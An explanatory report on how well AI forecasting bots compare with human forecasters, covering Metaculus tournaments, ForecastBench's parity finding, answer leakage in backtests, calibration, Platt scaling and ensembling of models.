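The scoring also favours forecasters who update often. Metaculus averages each score over the time a question is open, because it wants to show readers current forecasts. Suppose a question is open for 60 days and two forecasters both start at 30%. On day 20, news comes out that justifies 90%. One forecaster updates that day and the other on day 40, after which their forecasts match again. The faster forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.9/0.3) × 20/60, or 37 points, more than the other if the event happens, and 65 points less if it doesn't. If the true chance is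 90%, the faster forecaster leads by about 26 points on average on this one question, even though both interpret the news equally well. For comparison, the Pros' biggest average lead over the bots in any season was 20 points per question.

A bot can repeat its research every day for a few dollars a time, and few people will do that for fifty questions over four months. This speed helps anyone who needs current forecasts, but it is different from better judgement. The Metaculus bot tournaments score only the final forecast, so their results mostly exclude the advantage of speed.

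Luck also matters a lot. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a fair amount of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question contests. The Cup has dozens of serious competitors, many of them presumably much closer in skill than those two. Only two humans and two AIs from the spring top ten were also in the top ten when Alexander checked the summer standings, and Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th.

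The humans in the Cup chose to enter, for a share of a $5,000 prize, and are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, even though its author, a forecaster who works with Preseen, has an interest in promoting them. It also points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, consults his company's AI as he would another professional. So the Cup partly compares AIs working alone with people who have AI help, which if anything makes the AIs' results more impressive.

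A single AI could easily finish first by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for three in the top five, although bots built on similar models tend to make similar forecasts and so may get lucky together. The Cup is decent evidence that the best bots now belong among the best regular competitors on Metaculus, but very weak evidence about which of them is ahead.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The research organisation Epoch AI, which republishes the results, points out that models therefore can't have seen the outcomes in training.

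Each round has 500 questions. Half are *market questions*, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are *dataset questions*, such as whether armed conflict in some region will increase, which a program writes from templates and public statistics. The two halves count equally towards the overall score. On market questions, the forecasters see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

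AI systems and superforecasters have answered different questions, so FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date. If the market price is 70%, the forecaster predicts 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market. For its leaderboard, FRI converts these averages to a "Brier Index", on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

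The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. They forecast once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had outcomes.

### The parity finding

The claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models forecast. Another model then weighs their reasoning. The institute tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

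A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time. As with the Pro comparison in spring 2026, this is compatible with parity but doesn't establish it. FRI says that the 95% intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which FRI describes as a first. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, recalculates these scores with intervals. The figures here come from that analysis and are for August 2026.

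| Forecaster | Adjusted score on market questions | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 0.024, so Cassi could be better than the superforecasters by as much as 0.029 or worse by as much as 0.020. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the margin would still be about 0.017, because the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 questions.

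The evidence that AI matches superforecasters is stronger on dataset questions. FRI reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and that by July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. However, these questions reward looking up many figures and working out how often something has happened before, and FRI thinks language models have an advantage there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the 6,402 questions in an earlier version of the question pool came from a single database of armed conflicts.

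The Forecasting Research Institute's projection from nine months earlier was reasonably accurate. *How well can large language models predict the future*, published in October 2025, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. Assuming a linear trend, the paper projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

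July 2026 is four months before the projection's central date and well inside its interval. But the projection was for when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, while the July finding is that the data show no detectable difference between the two. A shrinking difference naturally becomes undetectable before it reaches zero, and this happens earlier when the data are noisier.

### Old human forecasts and visible market prices

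Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, complained that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years earlier, mostly alone and with little updating. It cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. The objection is fair, despite the company's obvious commercial interest. The Metaculus Pros discuss each question for days, so they are probably harder to beat than the ForecastBench superforecasters were. A reader of FRI's October announcement made the opposite complaint, that FRI compared a single model with the median of a whole group. This applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

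The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 in 2024, and Cassi beats it by about as much now. Despite the gap in time, the two results can be compared fairly if market prices are as accurate now as they were then. If prices have become more accurate, Cassi's task is harder than the superforecasters' was, and if they have become less accurate, it is easier. FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable over time and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Dominus estimates that correcting for the mix of questions would change the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

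The Brier Index is a bad guide to changes over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, reported an index of 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August, the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6 without their making any new forecasts, because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. On the underlying scale, the best AI went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better, yet its index barely changed.

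The visible market price matters more for what the benchmark can show. FRI reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment asks whether the top systems are doing any forecasting of their own. FRI runs its own simple models with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically get an index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would get 70.9.

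Most entries would have done better by copying the market. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the market when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis began.

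The superforecasters could also see the market price, and some of their written rationales mention it. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures how much each side adds to a market price. An AI that matches superforecasters at this might do much worse on a question that nobody is betting on. The Metaculus tournaments help test this because Metaculus tries to avoid questions with close equivalents on markets. The best bots had come close to the Pros in those tournaments too by 2026.

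### The claims of 2024

Claims that AI could forecast as well as people are older than any of these results. In *Approaching human-level forecasting with language models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues tested how well a system that searched the news could forecast questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. A version of GPT-4 approached the human crowd's accuracy but did not match it. Lu reports Brier scores of about 0.20 for the model and 0.149 for the crowd, where lower is better.

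Later that year, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made a stronger claim in *LLMs are superhuman forecasters*. On 177 Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd.

Even at face value, the lead was tiny. If the squared errors of the two sides differed by just 0.05 on a typical question, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.05/√177, or about 0.004, twice the gap. The system also got ahead only after a statistical correction to its probabilities. Its score before the correction was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, and the crowd got no such correction.

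Halawi tested the system on a different set of questions in September 2024 and reported that the result did not replicate. He and other critics also suspected that the system had picked up some answers from wrongly dated search results or from its training data. Nobody has shown how much this affected the score, but a small effect would have been enough to produce the lead of 0.0018.

### How the answers leak

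Both of these were retrospective tests, or backtests. Developers like them because they give results in hours instead of months. Backtests also let developers ask the same forecaster a question again, with different instructions and no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with people. Many companies that build forecasting bots use backtests to improve them.

To run a backtest, researchers pick a past date and collect questions that people could have asked then and that have since resolved. They choose a model whose training data end before that date, limit its searches to older pages, and score its forecasts immediately. Paleka and colleagues show how information from after that date can get in at each of these steps.

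Search is the most obvious place for later information to leak in. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may have a sidebar with today's headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. They still got a page dated January 14 that highlighted the prize, which the committee didn't announce until October.

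Filtering out such pages doesn't solve the whole problem, because a present-day search engine still ranks the old pages, and its ranking can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gives prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which hardly anyone outside the field would have searched for at the time. A model with these results in its prompt gets a hint about the pandemic, even though the pages predate it.

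Later information can also get in through the model's training data. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" to warn users that the model may lack information from after that date, but they don't guarantee that it has none. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Biden had met Xi in 2023. It answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of November 15. They concede that this might have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

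A model may also have seen other people's forecasts. Manifold users had been betting since 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that repeated their odds would match the crowd without any forecasting ability. This can happen in live tests too, as the ForecastBench prices show.

Finally, the choice of questions can give away the answer, even to a forecaster with no information from after the chosen date. Suppose somebody had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have been settled yet.

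Halawi and colleagues' questions include one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since the set contains only questions resolved by January 2024, the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another benchmark had such giveaways.

By a rough calculation, a model that answered 3.8% of the questions perfectly, when it would otherwise have scored 0.15 on them, would improve its average by about 0.006. That is small compared with the 0.05 gap between GPT-4 and the crowd in Halawi's study, so his main conclusion still holds. But the improvement is three times Phan's lead over the crowd. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't show that Phan's result was wrong, only that a lead of that size means very little in a backtest.

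Some researchers write questions from old news articles instead, but these questions can also give away their answers, because the press rarely reports that something didn't happen. One question in such a benchmark was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers that exploit such clues were right more than 80% of the time on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions.

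Most of the fixes that Paleka and colleagues propose are straightforward but have drawbacks. Researchers can keep only questions whose answer they could already have verified, whatever it turned out to be, which leaves fewer questions. They can assume a model's knowledge runs up to its release date, or at least a few months past its stated cutoff, which shortens the test period. They can search a fixed archive of reliably dated pages, and avoid hints in the search ranking by using a simple keyword search or older software, which will probably find worse material.

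They suggest dealing with copied forecasts by openly giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each model improves on it. ForecastBench now does something close to this with market questions.

Not every backtest leaks badly. Lu tested twelve models on 334 questions with news collected after the fact, and on 130 more with news collected on the day each question opened. The models didn't do noticeably better on the first set, as they should have if collecting the news later had let answers in. Lu thinks this may be because the models saw only short summaries of the articles. Her best models still did significantly worse than Metaculus's experts, as models did in the live tournaments of that period.

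### Bold bets on correlated questions

Even a clean test can rank the wrong forecaster first if many of its questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering a long list of questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election.

For example, suppose that two candidates are equally likely to win, and that every policy on the list has a 90% chance of going ahead if the first wins and a 10% chance if the second wins. An honest forecaster submits 50% for every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Another forecaster assumes that the first candidate will win and submits 90% for every question. This forecaster's expected score is 0.09 if the first candidate wins and 0.73 if the second does. The average is 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's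 0.25, but the second forecaster still finishes ahead half of the time.

When many entrants make different assumptions, someone who guessed right will nearly always finish first. People exploit this deliberately. The winner of a contest about events in 2022 said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than to make each one accurate. Language models may not be consistent enough to do this deliberately, but a model that happens to lean one way gets the same result. The effect also occurs outside backtests, and is another reason to be cautious about interpreting first place in a single season of the Cup.

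Repeating the test over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, makes it harder to win by luck, because the election is uncertain in only one of them. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't help. In the example, a gambler with an even chance of winning each period has a one in eight chance of winning three in a row.

Correlation also makes it hard to interpret a run of failures. A later post on Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. For instance, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The post describes this as another miss. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to think the misses may amount to one big mistake, since different AI capabilities tend to improve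 together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly in this field, and the record so far isn't enough to settle the question.

### What the tests leave out

Rare events have little effect on a benchmark's average Brier score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a test has 50 questions with a 50% chance of Yes and 50 with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the other questions, and averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions, and averages about 0.10. The second looks clearly better, although the first would be more useful to someone who wants warning of disasters.

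The tests also provide little evidence about forecasts over several years. The Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment noted in April that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer, faster for some forecasters than for others. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Riviere thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts over several years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

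Evidence accumulates slowly even for human forecasters. In summer and autumn 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

People can already check whether forecasters agree. Alexander asked two companies' AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring about the systems' basic competence. But all three may have started from the same discouraging history of cold vaccines, and if that history is a bad guide, all three forecasts will be wrong.

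A better test would be to remove all knowledge of recent decades from a model and have it forecast the events of those decades. This would also be a backtest, but it would require excluding far more history.

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Conditional forecasts are more useful for decisions than ordinary ones, but harder to score, because if the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. FRI tested AI systems on such questions around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, partly because they didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional was. The experts who described this to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions in 2026. They were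 working on a benchmark to measure this.

Someone choosing a policy usually needs to know what the policy would cause, which a conditional forecast may not show. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of already being weak before an election. If it is weak, the opposition wins 80% of the time and a slump follows 60% of the time. If it is strong, the opposition wins 40% of the time and a slump follows 20% of the time. Suppose also that who wins has no effect on the economy. A correct conditional forecast still gives a 47% chance of a slump if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, because a weak economy makes both an opposition win and a slump more likely.

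An AI forecaster could in principle deal with this by splitting the question into many cases, such as a weak economy with and without an opposition win, and comparing only cases that are otherwise alike. Ten yes-or-no background conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but a program could work through them if someone paid for the computing. At least one company already does something similar. No tournament can check the result, though, because each election happens only once and has only one winner.

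FRI gets around this by having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, an open-source version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like, so they can observe the true effect of the change and compare it with the forecast. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world. FRI hopes that accuracy will drop similarly in both from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, but nobody has tested this yet.

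## Are the bots' probabilities well calibrated?

Language models that forecast on their own have mostly been overconfident, while at least one combined forecast from several bots was too cautious. The typical error is around ten percentage points. Bot makers can remove part of it with a simple formula, but the right settings depend on the model and the questions.

### Calibration without accuracy, and the reverse

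The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened, across groups of similar forecasts. Researchers usually sort the forecasts into five or ten groups.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 40% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster gives 70% to the 40 events that happen and 30% to the 60 that don't. The second forecaster's ECE is much worse, at 0.30, because the 70% events always happen and the 30% events never do, but their Brier score is much better, at 0.09.

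A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates the two skills:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much that frequency varies between groups of events given different probabilities, so higher is better. Uncertainty, 0.24 here, is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the overall frequency as its probability. The total score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, so the first forecaster gets 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.09 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.09.

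Moving the second forecaster's probabilities towards 0% and 100% would make them perfect, but no such adjustment would help the first forecaster, who lacks information. The winning Metaculus bot of Q4 2024 had a milder version of the first forecaster's problem, since it was about as well calibrated as the Pros but much worse at discrimination.

### Single models without news

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models saw each question and its settlement rules but no news. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with very high reasoning effort. Nel concludes that all five are overconfident and that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

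The conclusion about reasoning probably comes from the models misinterpreting the prompt. They had to answer yes or no, then give their confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that assigns No a 90% probability should write 10, but it could easily write 90. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once.

Nel's other figures suggest the same thing. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, its answer was wrong 27.7% of the time, but in the calibration table only 33.7% of the events in this range happened. These figures can both be right only if GPT-5.2 often answered No when it gave a high number.

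| Model | Answered No | Gave a number below 50 | Published ECE | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Average confidence counts a forecast of 10% as 90% confidence in No, so it is about the same whichever way a model read the prompt. It is cruder than the ECE because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. By this measure, all five models were still overconfident, by 5 to 16 points, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, and Qwen3's gap is slightly larger than GPT-5.2's.

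Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have read the prompt as intended, so its ECE of 0.120 is more trustworthy. Some of that error is noise, because most groups contain only 20 to 40 forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who submitted the same probabilities would get an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Nel gives 0.03 to 0.05 as typical for superforecasters, but any forecaster would find that hard to achieve on 300 questions.

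The rest of Claude's error is clearest in its most confident forecasts. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, averaging 95%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5%, and seven of them happened, compared with about two if the forecasts had been well calibrated.

A larger test gave similar results. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, again without any news. In their Murphy decomposition for Claude Opus, reliability was 0.012 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.021) on the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. The square root of 0.012 is 0.11, so the model's forecasts typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points.

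Perfect calibration would lower Claude Opus's Brier score only from 0.193 to about 0.181. Its resolution was 0.034, out of a possible 0.215, so most of its error came from a lack of information about the individual questions. This is unsurprising for a model with no access to news. Submitting the overall frequency of Yes for every question would have scored 0.215, only slightly worse.

### Why combined forecasts can look too cautious

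Metaculus's first tournament seemed to show the opposite problem. In Q3 2024, Metaculus took the median forecast of nine top bots and found that events given a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. The bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did, and generally stayed closer to 50%. Metaculus first described this as a bias towards Yes, but a quarter later it described the same bots as underconfident.

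There are at least three possible reasons why this looks so different from KalshiBench: the models, the averaging and the questions.

The choice of model certainly affects calibration. On KalshiBench, all five models got the same questions and prompt, and their forecasts were not averaged, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was more than three times as large for Qwen3 as for Claude.

Averaging the forecasts of calibrated bots can make the result underconfident, and the effect grows as the bots' information differs more. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two bots each find an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each bot forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on its clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the chance given both clues is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, but the average is still 80%. If both bots had found the same clue, 80% would have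 been correct.

Averaging can also hide overconfidence. If each of these bots had wrongly said 94% based on its own clue, the average would still have been right, both when the bots agreed and when they disagreed and it came to 50%.

Averaging doesn't always make forecasts too cautious. The Q4 2024 winner, pgodzinai, ran two models eight times in total, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. It was well calibrated, according to Metaculus. Its maker had also told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.

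Part of the Q3 result is probably due to that season's split multiple-choice questions, on which the bots' probabilities often added up to more than 150%. With five options, of which exactly one comes true, forecasts that add up to 150% average 30% for events that happen 20% of the time. That gap is similar to 29% against 12%, and it would appear even if every bot worked alone. Plotting calibration separately for the split questions would show how much of the problem they caused.

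The Metaculus bots could also search the news, unlike the models in KalshiBench. The most direct way to isolate the effect of averaging would be to compare a bot's separate forecasts with their combination on the same questions. Metaculus's own bots would suit this test because they make five forecasts per question.

### Platt scaling

Bot makers can correct both a lean towards Yes and too much or too little confidence with a method called Platt scaling:

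logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + c, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. The bot maker picks the a and c that would have given the best scores on resolved questions. When c = 0, the correction moves forecasts towards 50% if a is below 1 and away from 50% if a is above 1.

For a forecast of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the logit is ln(19) = 2.94. If the bot is overconfident, multiplying the logit by a = 0.7 lowers it to 2.06 and the forecast to 89%. If the bot is too cautious, multiplying by a = 1.3 raises the logit to 3.83 and the forecast to 98%.

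The constant c moves all forecasts in the same direction. After Q3 2024, Metaculus suggested lowering the bots' 30% forecasts to 20%. Setting c = −0.54 and leaving a at 1 does this, but also lowers 70% to 58%. Setting a = 1.64 and leaving c at 0 also lowers 30% to 20%, but raises 70% to 80%. A bot maker therefore needs results from both high and low forecasts to know which correction is right.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts from its Q1 and Q2 2025 tournaments. The bots' Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.00052) and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p = 0.000053). The two tournaments had 424 and 348 questions (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*; Metaculus), and more than half of them were yes-or-no questions.

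A gain of 0.016 means the original forecasts were typically off by at least 13 percentage points, since 0.13² is about 0.017. This is close to the figure for Claude Opus on Polymarket. But Metaculus's summary doesn't give the fitted values of a and c, so it's unclear whether the bots were too confident, too cautious or too inclined towards Yes. It also doesn't specify whether the corrections were tested on questions other than those used to fit them. If they weren't, the gains are somewhat exaggerated.

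Other developers use this correction too. It put Phan and colleagues' system slightly ahead of the Metaculus crowd in 2024, and Metaculus notes that the AIA Forecaster, which combines several AI agents, applies it as the last step.

Platt scaling can't turn a poorly informed bot into a good forecaster. As long as the slope a is positive, it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so a bot that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones still can't after the correction.

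### Why last season's correction may fail

A correction that worked last season can make forecasts worse if the share of questions resolving Yes changes. In Q2 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament resolved Yes. In spring 2026, 33% did, according to Metaculus. For a simple bot that forecast 33% on every question, the best correction in Q2 2025 would have been to lower each forecast to 20%, which would have improved its Brier score by 0.017. In spring 2026, the same correction would have worsened the score by 0.017, because 33% was already right. A better bot would infer some of the change from the questions themselves and lose less from the correction.

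Changing the model can have the same effect. Bot makers often switch models, sometimes mid-season, and a correction for an overconfident model makes a cautious one even more cautious. The right correction can also change from one quarter to the next. On Metaculus, lowering forecasts of 30% to 20% would have helped the bot team in Q3 2024, but would probably have hurt it the following quarter, when the team consisted of a single well-calibrated bot, pgodzinai.

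One competitor in Q2 2025 tried a cruder fix, barring its bot from forecasting above 50% because the bot had done badly when it predicted Yes. The competitor later told Metaculus that this was a mistake, because other bots got the points by correctly predicting Yes.

Small samples also make the correction uncertain. The highest and lowest groups of Claude Opus 4.5's KalshiBench forecasts imply an a of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly −0.3, which would lower a 95% forecast to 71%. But these groups contain only 56 forecasts in total, so a few different outcomes would change the correction a lot.

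### Capping extreme forecasts

Metaculus reports that 38% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 capped their bots' forecasts. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% among the bottom half.

Metaculus's baseline score is a version of the logarithmic score. It equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Wilson gives its range as −897 to 100, with 0 for a forecast of 50%.

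| Confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6 | −332 |
| 99% | 98.6 | −564 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | −897 |

A bot that submits 95% instead of 99.9% scores 7 points lower when it is right and 565 points higher when it is wrong. Capping its forecasts at 95% therefore raises its average score if more than about 1.3% of these near-certain forecasts turn out wrong.

Bots can easily be wrong that often through mistakes that have little to do with judgement. For example, a bot may read an old article, conclude that an event has already happened and submit 99.9%. Platt scaling with a = 0.7 would still leave this forecast above 99%. An AI trader that makes the same mistake can lose real money.

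Capping slightly lowers a bot's score, on average, when the outcome is nearly certain. If the true chance is 2% and a bot can't go below 5%, it loses about 1.7 points per question on average. Avoiding one mistaken forecast of 99.9% makes up for that loss on more than 300 questions. The benefit of capping therefore depends on how often a bot makes such mistakes, which may be why capping was linked to good scores in autumn 2025 but no longer was by spring 2026.

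One tournament comparison suggests that capping forecasts may help. In Q2 2025, TomL2bot, which capped its forecasts, averaged 9.5 points, while Metaculus's own bot with the same model averaged 4.6. But the margins of error overlap, and TomL2bot also had a different prompt, which its maker had spent a lot of time on.

Some models also have trouble expressing small differences in probability near 0% and 100%. One bot maker told Metaculus that he asked models for forecasts to the nearest percent, but they mostly answered in multiples of 5% or 10%. A model that does this can't distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% one unless the scaffold combines several answers.

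### Do related answers fit together?

Calibration can be measured only after events have resolved, but some errors are visible immediately. In Q3 2024, Metaculus asked bots and Pros for the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies at the end of September would be

- (A) more than $1.5 trillion,
- (B) more than $2 trillion, or
- (C) more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion.

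Since A happens exactly when either B or C does, the probabilities of B and C should add up to that of A. Across groups of questions like this one, the Pros' median forecasts for B and C added up to 1.02 times their forecast for A. The bot team's figure was 1.24, and most individual bots were considerably worse.

In a market, other traders could exploit this. Suppose a bot values A at 50 cents and B and C at 62 cents together. A trader could buy A from the bot for 50 cents and sell the bot B and C for 62. If A happens, the dollar from A covers the dollar owed on B or C, and if it doesn't, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps 12 cents either way.

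These results are from models that were current in 2024. Since early 2025, Metaculus has asked multiple-choice questions directly, which forces the probabilities to add up to 100%. This removed the arithmetic error, but the bots still did worse on these questions than on other types.

Another kind of consistency is giving the same answer when asked the same question again. The startup ManticAI told Wilson and Bash that reasoning models seemed to do this better than other models when given the same information. That makes a single forecast depend less on luck, but a model can still repeat the same wrong probability every time.

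## Does combining several models give better forecasts?

Averaging several runs of the same model cancels only the errors that change from run to run. Averaging forecasts from different models can cancel more, because the models may also make different mistakes. In most tests so far, an average of a few good models has been somewhat more accurate than a typical model in the group, and occasionally more accurate than the best one. Nearly all the gain comes from the first few models, and adding weak ones tends to make the forecast worse.

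### The silicon crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test, reported in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They gave twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models, 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, and took the median of all the answers. They compared this with the median human forecast in the tournament, where 925 people made at least one forecast.

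Schoenegger and colleagues found that the models' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the human crowd, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). The models did significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time (p = 0.026). The researchers concluded that a crowd of models can rival a human crowd.

Thirty-one questions are too few to establish that the models forecast as well as the humans. Going by the published standard deviations, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.08, so the models could have been as much as 0.09 worse than the humans or 0.07 better. The study's equivalence test found that the two crowds were equal to within 0.081, but that margin is wider than the gap of 0.06 between the human crowd and someone who answers 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25. With so few questions,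 even the human crowd's score is not significantly better than 0.25 (p is about 0.09), but that doesn't mean the human forecasters knew nothing.

The human benchmark was also fairly weak, because anyone could join the tournament and the forecasts came from the first days of each question. The Pro Forecasters, who clearly beat the bots in Q3 2024, were a stronger benchmark.

The study is also weak evidence for combining models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd of twelve models that included it, and two other models also beat the crowd. GPT-4 was an obvious favourite beforehand, despite its poor result in Schoenegger and Park's earlier test.

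The models' answers averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. If the true chances had averaged 57%, about 18 events would have happened, give or take two or three, so luck could explain part of the gap. Taking a median can't remove an upward bias that most of the models share.

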